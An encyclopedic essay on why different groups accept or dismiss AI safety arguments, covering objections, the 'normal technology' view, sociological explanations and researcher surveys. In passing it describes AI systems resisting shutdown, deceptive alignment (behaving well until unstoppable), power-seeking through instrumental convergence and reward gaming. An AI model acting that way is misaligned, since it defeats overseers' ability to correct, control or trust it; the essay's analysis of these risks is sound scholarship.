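# The sociology of AI safety arguments: who adopts them, who dismisses them, and why

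## The arguments and the groups that respond to them

AI safety arguments are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophic harm, through loss of control or misuse, and that this calls for action now. The worst harms at issue are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some company heads, scientists and officials publicly accept the arguments. Others, often with the same training, find them confused, premature or self-serving. The sociology of AI safety arguments studies this division and how people's work, income and social circle incline them one way or the other. It does not settle who is right, because people can reach correct views for social or financial reasons. A researcher might believe a true claim because her funder likes it, or an executive might doubt a false one because it would hurt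 his sales. Any explanation offered for belief must therefore be applicable to disbelief too.

### Loss of control, misuse and racing

According to the usual argument from loss of control, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), AI systems get better at pursuing distant goals through long sequences of actions without human supervision as they become more capable, and those goals are likely to conflict with human welfare. One reason for the conflict is that designers find it hard to specify what they want. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt most of the argument, give a well-known example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which a program learning to race boats circled the same targets indefinitely to score points instead of heading for the finish line.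 The other reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources because that yields more paperclips, even if nobody gave it malice or a wish to survive.

Catastrophic misuse can happen even when an AI system does what its users intend. It requires only a person or government with bad intentions and a system that makes up for the skill or manpower they lack. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 catalogue by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that includes bioterrorism, cyberterrorism, state surveillance and autonomous warfare.

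Racing between developers is a reason to expect either disaster even if most developers want to avoid both. When firms or states compete, the one that spends longest on testing and oversight risks losing to one that spends less, so each has a motive to cut back. In its geopolitical form, the argument is about an AI contest between the United States and China. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that stories about existential risk make the prospect of China "winning" more frightening, and that the resulting tension may add to the danger as much as reduce it.

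### From a small circle to general debate

Worry of this kind is nearly as old as the field. Wang traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate the people who built them. It stayed a minority interest for decades. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, convened a panel on long-term futures. Its members ended up sceptical of both an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and any large-scale loss of control. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reprints their conclusion. Meanwhile a small community of writers, researchers and donors developed the arguments, and thousands of practitioners signed open letters in favour of making AI safe as well as capable. The audience changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In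 March 2023 the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many people working in AI signed a letter seeking a pause in development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. News stories put the word "extinction" in their headlines the same day, including the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

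A one-sentence statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Microsoft's chief technology officer; several Chinese professors; and a member of the US Congress. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that executives of Meta were missing. The statement contains no argument, so the only new reason it gives readers to fear AI is the list of people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety said openly that people found such concerns difficult to voice, and that the list was meant to create "common knowledge", so that anyone who worried in private would learn how many experts worried too, and would know that everyone else had learned it.

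### The standard objections

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected more than thirty objections to AI safety arguments. He is an advocate for AI safety who compares his opponents to people who deny climate change, so his list is more useful than his explanation of why they object. Five objections recur often enough to describe separately.

Many critics hold that advanced AI is too far off to worry about now. Yampolskiy records a version of this argument in which superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away, so effort spent on them now is wasted. He answers that safety methods might take even longer to develop, and that nobody can rule out an early arrival. A newer version is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan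 granted that capabilities were rising fast but said that there are so many bottlenecks to putting them to use that AI will take decades to change the world.

Others say that AI is a tool with no goals of its own, and that it would seek self-preservation or control only if somebody programmed it to. If that is right, instrumental convergence does not apply. But the convergence argument requires only that a system have a goal of some kind, not a built-in drive, and developers now build systems to pursue goals over many steps. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore defend the narrower claim that an agent trained to maximise one score over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

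The most intuitive objection is that a machine needs electricity and has no body, so people can unplug it. Advocates reply that an agent that anticipates being switched off has a reason to prevent it, whatever its goal. It might behave well until nobody can stop it, a possibility that researchers call deceptive alignment. The objection holds for a system that people know is dangerous and still control, but advocates fear one that people don't recognize as dangerous or can no longer control.

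Another complaint is that the whole topic distracts from present harms. It comes largely from the AI ethics research community, which focuses on harms such as bias and exploitation, whereas the AI safety community focuses on failures and loss of control of advanced systems. Wang phrases the ethics community's question as "safety for whom?" and gives the example of hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities while running as intended. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, US vice president Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that anyone has to choose between the two concerns, and would count work on both as AI safety and bring both sets of researchers into political discussions. That would settle the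 dispute over the label, but would hardly settle the one over money and attention.

Some critics suspect that the warnings are hype. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline on the May 2023 statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is understandable, because an executive who says that his product might end humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Wang likewise thinks that terms such as "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. Yampolskiy makes the opposite accusation, that people whose salaries and stock options depend on unobstructed development cannot easily admit that their product is unsafe. Both charges concern the speakers' motives, and a firm that exaggerates or denies a danger for profit may still be right about whether the danger exists.

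### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, combines several of these objections into a single position. They use "normal" to put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, not to call it trivial. In a guide published that September in their newsletter of the same name, they deny being AI sceptics. Their central claim is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it, so firms, regulators and users have many places to intervene.

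The economic half of the case rests on the delay between an invention and its widespread use. Someone has to turn a method into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factory owners who installed electric motors saw little gain until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, and it took nearly 40 years from Edison's first generating station for the effect on productivity to show. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes for decisions such as criminal risk assessment, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases.

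The argument's claims about safety are separate from the rest of it, and one can accept either without the other. "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a causal chain from capability to power, and from power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence expect very capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep AI from acquiring power, using audits, monitoring, restricted access and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They argue that the paperclip story fails because organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips from a shop because someone told it to be quick would be shut down immediately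 and redesigned.

The obvious objection is that a system might be deceptively aligned, passing every lesser test because it is waiting for more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. Much of the dispute depends on whether good behaviour under supervision predicts good behaviour with more power. If it does, their gradual path to trust is a safeguard, but if it does not, that path gives power to whichever systems are best at appearing safe.

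"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of striking the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0 or 100 per cent, and further measurement settled which. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because further observation is unlikely to resolve it. The paper uses this distinction to argue for research. The distinction gives less support to doing nothing else in the meantime, because the asteroid's true chance could also have been 100 per cent.

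One response to the argument that AI developers will race at the expense of safety draws on history. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms all skimped on safety while other people bore the cost, and the races stopped once regulation shifted that cost to the firms. This response explicitly excludes military AI, the case where a regulator is hardest to find.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede more on misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they agree that the risks are real and that attackers need not wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They would rather governments spend on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own software, than restrict which models companies may release. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts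 their account of jobs but rejects their account of danger, and they report that many readers do the same. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that it does not follow from this that AI is like earlier technologies. In a 2026 keynote lecture to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan himself called the framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

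A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, expected "AI as normal technology" to become a catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks". Narayanan and Kapoor say that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries told them the idea matched what they already thought. Both observations are anecdotes, and the second comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, but they suggest that the position appeals to people who deploy technology or write rules for it.

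### Rejecting an argument and ranking it lower

Two people can oppose the same safety measure while disagreeing about the facts. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who separates denial ("this can't be a real problem") from deflection, in which people accept the problem but think something else deserves the effort. The word "deflection" implies a criticism that is not always deserved. A health minister who thinks AI could cause extinction but spends her budget on malaria has ranked the argument below another concern without rejecting it. She might fund AI safety if her budget doubled, whereas someone who thinks the argument is confused would not fund it at any budget.

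People who argue that AI has no goals, or that humans can switch it off, are rejecting at least the risk of losing control of it. Those who say the danger is too far off usually accept that it exists but dispute its urgency. Those who object that AI is already causing harm are mostly ranking present harms above catastrophic ones, though some also find the catastrophic scenarios fanciful. Narayanan, for example, told Mounk that existential threats are valid things to worry about and that he is glad people research them, but in the 2025 essay he and Kapoor write that, if AI is normal technology, inequality, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more. On a questionnaire that asks only whether AI risk should be a priority, he would give the same answer as someone who doesn't believe in the risk at all.

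### The groups and three grades of uptake

Six groups are relevant here. AI firms choose what to build and earn money from it. Academics, in both the safety and the ethics communities, supply much of the expertise that the other groups use. Laboratory staff see the systems before outsiders do and depend on the firms for their pay. Other workers mostly encounter AI when an employer introduces it. Governments can compel others to act. The public can vote, buy or refuse to buy. Individuals often fit more than one group. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories under only two labels, and placed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, among "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, among "Other Notable Figures".

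A group can adopt an argument to three degrees. It can repeat the argument, say that it believes the argument, or give up money, time, position or power because of it. Yampolskiy classifies people who accept the risk but do nothing about it as being in "denial", which puts those who say they believe the argument in the same category as those who reject it.

The May 2023 statement shows how far apart the grades of adoption can be. The heads of three leading AI firms signed a sentence about extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks, the center's director, called for an effort on the scale of the world's work against nuclear war, but the signatories had signed only the sentence, which doesn't commit anyone to spend anything, support any law or stop any project. Their firms went on building more capable systems. The signatures therefore prove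 that the executives repeated the argument and, if we take them at their word, believed it, but they are not evidence that the firms made any sacrifice for it. Nor do they prove insincerity, since an executive who accepts the racing argument may think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. A chief executive with a product to sell risked little, whereas a young academic whose colleagues thought the subject disreputable may have risked some of her standing.

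## Explanations for uneven uptake

People have offered six main explanations for why one person signs a statement about extinction and another with the same training refuses. Each may be following a material interest. Their confidence may depend on how closely they work with the technology. One of them may never have read the arguments, or may belong to a profession whose members distrust such arguments. The arguments may fit one person's politics and conflict with the other's. Or the two may have drawn different conclusions from what AI systems do. People tend to apply these explanations to their opponents and credit their own side with good judgement. Yampolskiy, for example, attributes scepticism to conflicts of interest, ignorance, the wrong expertise and bias, but presents belief in AI risk as agreement with a "scientific consensus".

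### The symmetry principle

The sociologist David Bloor argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that true and false beliefs need the same kinds of explanation, which he called the symmetry principle. A historian who explains Galileo's astronomy by his telescope and his opponents' astronomy by their religion breaks this principle, which requires asking what both sides saw, what they had learned to expect and what they stood to gain. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, contrasts the school that grew up around such ideas with an older sociology of knowledge, which asked only how far "social factors" might influence what people think. The newer school treats all scientific knowledge as social, including the parts that turned out to be right.

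The sociologist Harry Collins illustrates symmetry with Holy Communion. Some Christians believe that the bread and wine represent Christ's body and blood, and others believe that they become them. A sociologist explains the difference by the histories of the two groups, not by any property of the bread. Symmetry looks easy to apply here because no test of the bread would change anyone's mind. But AI systems keep changing and people can test them, so an account of beliefs about AI has to allow for evidence as a cause of both true and false beliefs. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital sepsis tool that did well in its maker's tests. Anyone who trusted the tool because of those results held a false belief because of evidence.

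### Material interest

Financial interests can lead a firm to either accept or dismiss arguments about AI risk. In the simpler account, firms dismiss the risk to protect their revenue. Yampolskiy compares AI developers to the tobacco companies that vouched for cigarettes and the oil companies that denied a link between their product and climate change. He thinks developers fear that any concession would lead to extra safety costs, a loss of competitiveness or a moratorium. Academics can have the same motive. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers, whom he doesn't name, objected to a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because it might harm the field's development and funding.

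In the opposite account, firms publicize the risk, partly as advertising, since a product described as dangerous also sounds powerful, and partly to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. In a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners can end up helping an industry do this. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and neither group had to deceive the other or even meet. Critics who apply this to AI cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers.

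A rule that applies to every firm can still burden a large firm's smaller rivals more. Suppose a licence to train advanced models costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $50 million. The large firm might reasonably want licences to be required even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

Commercial motives can explain any position a firm takes on AI risk if denial is read as protecting revenue and warnings are read as advertising or an attempt to hurt rivals. To test these explanations, we need to specify in advance which firms will do which. If firms want to protect revenue, those with the most sales at stake should deny the risk most firmly. If they want to burden rivals, the largest developers should support licences and tests with high fixed costs but fight any rule whose cost grows with their sales,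 while small firms and firms that give their models away should oppose those licences and tests. If they want to advertise, they should talk about the dangers of future models and play down those of the model on sale. All three motives would struggle to explain a leading developer accepting a rule that cost it more than its rivals, so firms' conduct is better evidence than their statements.

Employees' opinions provide a weaker test of the influence of salaries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) compares researchers in firms with those in universities, using a survey of more than 4,000 people. Those in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared to 2 per cent in universities. Both results are what one would expect if salaries influence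 opinions. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4) and the effect on jobs (9 per cent against 7), which is harder to explain by salary if their pay depends on enthusiasm for AI. The differences are small, and people who dislike the industry may avoid working in it.

### Distance from the work

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had previously studied the people behind American nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), described three positions at increasing distances from the production of technical knowledge. Doubt about a technology is fairly high among the people closest to that work, lowest among those at a middle distance (the trough), and highest among those farthest away. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people who build a technology will trust it most and the people who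 know nothing about it will fear it.

The people closest to the work produce the knowledge. In the missile case, they were the engineers who designed and tested guidance systems. They knew which figures relied on someone's judgement and how a test launch differed from a wartime one, so they had specific doubts even if they believed in the project. Their equivalents in AI are the researchers who train and evaluate models.

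One step away from the producers are people who are committed to the technology but rely only on what the producers tell them. A missile programme manager, for example, receives an accuracy figure without the arguments behind it, and his plans depend on the figure being right. He has the least doubt of anyone. In AI, this group would include executives, investors and officials who have built a strategy on what developers tell them.

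The people furthest away, who have no commitment to the technology or are committed to a rival one, have the most doubt. Supporters of manned bombers, for example, had good reason to question whether missiles would hit their targets. A researcher who has spent her career on a different approach to AI is in this position, as is a critic who distrusts AI companies.

MacKenzie's certainty trough describes doubt about a technology, which differs from doubt about AI safety arguments. An executive who is certain that AI will be immensely powerful may conclude that it will cure cancer or that it will kill everyone. Applying the trough to safety arguments means treating the arguments as the technology. The producers are then the researchers who develop the arguments and run experiments on misbehaving models, and the committed users are the campaigners, donors and officials who quote the arguments.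 The trough predicts that the campaigners will be more certain of catastrophe than the researchers. It would fail if the researchers were the most certain, or if doubt rose steadily with distance from the research.

Collins calls a similar idea "distance lends enchantment". He says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that science looks more "decisively perfect—or wrong" to people who are further from it. His reason is that experimental skill is partly tacit, so when a scientist fails to replicate a result, her colleagues can always ask whether the result was false or she did the experiment badly. Outsiders don't see that argument. Collins seems to contradict MacKenzie, because he considers outsiders certain while MacKenzie considers them doubtful. But they differ partly in wording, since a critic who is certain that missiles will miss is also very doubtful about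 missiles. Neither pattern obviously accounts for the many people who have no opinion.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found problems with the certainty trough. She had difficulty separating producers of models from users, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at noticing their models' faults. The same could happen in AI, since laboratory staff both build models and use them at work, and someone who has spent years on a system may be slow to see its faults.

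O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment", because researchers hold more varied and uncertain views than the public debate suggests. But views can vary without anyone being uncertain, as they would if half of a field were certain that AI is safe and the other half certain that it is deadly. On one policy question, about which data AI companies may use to train their models, 25 per cent of the British public answered "don't know", compared to 5 per cent of the researchers. A better test would be to ask people at several distances from the work how confident they are in the same technical claim.

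### Exposure to the arguments

Yampolskiy says that many critics have not read the main books and survey papers on AI risk, and that others know only weak versions of the arguments. O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have often blamed ignorance for public mistrust of new technologies too, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. People have therefore used ignorance to explain both too much fear of technology in general and too little fear of AI.

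One possible explanation is that people move towards whatever they read. If so, people who read a safety argument for the first time should become more worried and stay worried, and those who dismiss the arguments should know them less well than those who accept them. A link between familiarity and worry would not confirm the explanation, because people who find an argument convincing tend to read more about it. An experiment that assigns readers to arguments at random avoids this problem. The explanation fails if well-informed people are just as likely as others to dismiss the arguments, or if reading them changes few minds for long.

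What people read also matters. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that criticism of the idea that AI poses an existential risk has appeared particularly in popular media. Someone who follows Yampolskiy's advice to read the leading books will probably find more arguments for AI risk than against it. That reader may become more worried without becoming better at judging the dispute.

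### Training and competition between disciplines

People learn from their profession what counts as a good reason. A machine-learning researcher who trusts experiments may ignore a long chain of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, whereas a philosopher may see no other way to study them. The researcher may think that such reasoning gives her no basis for estimating the probability of disaster, which is different from estimating it and finding it low.

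*The practice of climate simulation and its social and political context* (Petersen, 2008) describes a similar split among climate modellers, who knew the same science but disagreed about how good a model had to be. In the 1990s, many models that combined the ocean and the atmosphere needed an artificial correction, known as flux adjustment, to keep the simulated climate stable. "Pragmatists" accepted the correction because they thought it had little effect on the results and it let them give policymakers something useful. "Purists" worried that it concealed errors and made modellers complacent. Petersen draws on work by Simon Shackley and colleagues, who traced the split to such things as the modellers' previous experience, their laboratories' missions and their sources of funding.

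Disciplines also compete over who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy argues that building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put emergency exits. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, makes the opposite complaint about prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs who warned between 2014 and 2018 that AI threatened humanity's existence, and whose expertise in other fields was undeniable but whose knowledge of AI was questionable. Each standard would exclude some of the other side's best-known speakers.

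Research funding gives people another reason to care who wins the debate. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos 2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, most of them conducted before the current boom. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research by making people hope for, or fear, more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding. This suggests that academics may resent alarming claims about AI while benefiting from the attention they attract.

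If training and competition explain uptake, a person's discipline should predict her views better than her seniority or employer does. Researchers would also describe AI risk in ways that make their own field seem indispensable, and would become more receptive to the arguments when their departments receive money for safety work. It would count against this explanation if people in the same discipline disagreed as much as people in different ones. Yampolskiy and Narayanan disagree about AI risk even though both are computer scientists, so discipline cannot fully explain uptake.

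### Worldview, politics and group identity

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to worry about based on how they think society should work. Someone who distrusts large companies will readily believe that they are building something dangerous, while someone who distrusts government may suspect that the danger is an excuse for regulation. Group identity makes such views harder to abandon, because a person who changes her mind may lose friends.

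People in climate politics have drawn opposite conclusions from the same premise. Petersen describes environmentalists who thought the climate might be too complicated to model properly and concluded that governments should take precautions. The coal and oil lobby could use the same premise to argue that nobody should take the models seriously. But lobbyists earn a living from their conclusions, so material interest could explain this case as well as worldview could. Petersen also cites a cleaner example, surveys of climate scientists by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch. North American scientists had less confidence in climate models than German ones did and saw less urgent need for a political response. The surveys don't show whether the scientists' politics influenced their opinion of the models or the reverse.

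AI researchers' expectations about the future seem to affect how they respond to safety arguments. O'Donovan and colleagues asked them whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broadly human abilities, is inevitable. Of those who thought so, 5 per cent gave existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared to 1 per cent of those who did not. People who doubted that AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent, compared to 2 per cent). Expecting AGI may make people take the safety arguments more seriously, but it does not make them want to slow down. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

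O'Donovan and colleagues also drew on feminist sociology to predict that marginalised groups of researchers would have different priorities. Eight per cent of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. The difference is small in absolute terms, and because it concerns only people's greatest worry, it does not show that women reject arguments about catastrophe.

If worldview drives uptake, opinions about AI risk should correlate with opinions about unrelated matters, such as taxation or climate change. A government's position should also change when a new party takes office, even if AI has not changed. Once political parties take opposing sides on AI risk, their supporters should follow. The explanation fails if opinions about AI do not follow these divisions, or if many people change their minds while their friends and parties do not.

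### Evidence

People may also change their minds because AI systems change. On this explanation, an argument about future systems becomes more convincing when existing systems start to behave as it predicted, and less convincing if they become more capable without doing so. If this is right, groups with different interests should shift their views in the same direction after the same events, and those who see the evidence first should shift first.

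The timing of public warnings fits this explanation. Galanos notes in the 2019 article that the warnings of 2014 to 2018 followed a technical revival that began after 2010. But better systems also bring more publicity and investment, either of which could have produced the warnings. Studying laboratory staff, who use new models before the public does, could help separate the effect of evidence from that of publicity. Their opinions should change during testing if evidence is the cause, but only after the launch, along with everyone else's, if publicity is the cause.

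Evidence can also leave a disagreement intact. Suppose two people each think there is a 10 per cent chance that current training methods produce dangerously deceptive systems, and a laboratory then catches a model deceiving its testers. One person considers this result four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate to about 31 per cent. The other thinks the test would have provoked deception in any model, so he shouldn't raise his estimate at all. To explain why only she changed her estimate, we have to know why they interpreted the test differently, and the reason may be their training or their politics. It would count more heavily against the evidence explanation if people's views shifted when they changed jobs or funders but not when the systems changed.

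### The genetic fallacy and the replies

Yampolskiy classes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, among "professional skeptics" with a predisposition to question everything. This comes close to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origins instead of the reasons for it. Shermer had argued that doomsday scenarios need a long series of steps, any of which might fail. This is a serious argument, even if it is the sort of thing professional sceptics say. If a scenario needs ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. To answer Shermer, an advocate has to show that there are fewer steps, that they are more likely, or that there are several routes to the same disaster.

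In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023), a philosopher who helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. By that standard, an 11 per cent chance of extinction is enormous. Price thinks that even well-qualified commentators overlook this rule when they dismiss AI risk, so he attributes their dismissal to a mistake in reasoning rather than to greed or ignorance. A sceptic can accept the rule and still say that the 80 per cent figures are invented, and the speaker's employer doesn't affect the strength of either argument.

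Motives are relevant when a speaker asks to be trusted. The 2023 statement on extinction relied on authority, so readers had good reason to ask what the signatories might gain. If readers conclude that an executive would have signed whether or not the danger was real, his signature gives them no evidence for or against the danger. The same is true of a denial from an executive who would have denied the danger in any case.

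People often say that explanations of their views misdescribe those views. Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that a supporter of AI safety might accuse of dismissing long-term risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they say that they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously, and that both the people who praise AI as a saviour and those who fear it as an existential threat ignore the question of who is responsible for it. If that is right, what needs explaining is why they rank accountability first. An executive accused of seeking regulatory capture can reply that large companies also find airline safety rules easier to afford, and that this is no reason to let small airlines skip inspections. He might be sincere and also make money from the rule, and his argument could still be correct. Yandle's Baptists could likewise have been right about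 drink even though the bootleggers supported the same laws.

### Predictions for each group

Some explanations predict the same thing about a group, so evidence about that group can't be used to distinguish them. If laboratory staff play down the risk, for instance, the reason could be their pay, their training or their colleagues' opinions. The explanations are easier to tell apart when someone changes job without changing profession, or when a new model appears and nobody's income is affected.

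| Explanation | Firms | Academics | Workers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest: protecting revenue | Firms with the most sales at stake deny the risk most | Researchers with industry funding deny it more than their colleagues | Laboratory staff with valuable shares deny it most | States with large AI industries resist safety rules |
| Interest: advertising and burdening rivals | Leading firms warn about future models and support rules with high fixed costs, which small firms oppose | Researchers who depend on safety grants emphasise catastrophe | Staff repeat the warnings that help their employer | Officials adopt rules that suit the leading firms |
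| Distance from the work | Executives are more certain than their engineers | Safety researchers are less certain than the campaigners who quote them | Technical staff have more doubts than sales staff | Officials who rely on developers' briefings have few doubts |
| Exposure | Managers who read safety arguments come to accept them | Those who dismiss the arguments know them less well | Worry rises after staff read the arguments | Acceptance follows briefings by advocates |
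| Training and competition | Managers' views follow their professional background | Views follow discipline, and each field claims the problem for itself | Engineers and policy staff in the same firm disagree | Policy depends on which discipline supplies the advisers |
| Worldview and identity | A firm's position follows its founders' convictions, even at a cost | Views follow politics and social circle more than discipline | Views follow party and friends more than employer | Policy changes when the ruling party does |
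| Evidence | Rival firms move the same way after the same findings | Disciplines move closer together as evidence accumulates | Staff who test new models change their minds first | Governments of different parties respond alike to the same incidents |

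## Surveys of AI researchers

The two largest published surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparable. The median answer was 5 per cent, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) concluded that concern about existential risk is "widely held" in the field. In the summer of 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3 per cent named existential risk, and the team concluded that most researchers think of AI as a normal technology.

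### The two designs

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, sending 20,066 invitations and receiving 2,778 responses. Almost every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, they divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the second, they estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the second question. One gave no cause or deadline, one specified that the cause was humans being unable to control advanced AI, and one set a limit of 100 years.

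When researchers divided 100 per cent among possible outcomes, the median chance they gave to extremely bad ones was 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. When asked directly, between 41 and 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more, depending on the version of the question. The median was 10 per cent for the version about losing control and 5 per cent for the others. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more.

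The London team drew its names at random from researchers with AI papers on a website where work is posted before peer review. Its final dataset contains 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 responded to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the answers and assigned each one up to three of 51 categories. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse through error or inappropriate application (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent).

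| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Population | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | Authors of AI papers posted online from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Invitations | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | The "one thing" that worries the respondent most |
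| Result | Median of 5 per cent, or 10 per cent on one wording | 3.4 per cent existential risk, 4.0 per cent alignment and control |

### One researcher, two answers

A computer-vision researcher could have taken part in both surveys and given these different answers without changing her mind. In 2023 she might have told AI Impacts that the probability of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, because she couldn't rule it out. In 2024 she might have told the London team that her greatest worry was that fake videos are damaging elections. She would regard fake videos as a harm that is happening now, and extinction as a possibility at some unknown date. If every researcher answered as she did, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 per cent and the London team would report that existential risk was nobody's greatest worry.

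A researcher might put the chance of extinction at only 1 per cent, but multiply it by eight billion people, get 80 million expected deaths and name extinction as their greatest worry. Their answers would lower the average probability in AI Impacts' survey and raise the share naming extinction in the London team's. We can therefore infer little about researchers' priorities from the probabilities they give, or about those probabilities from their answers to the open question. In particular, the London result doesn't mean that 97 per cent of researchers dismiss existential risk.

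AI Impacts found much the same priorities as the London team. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. AI Impacts also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

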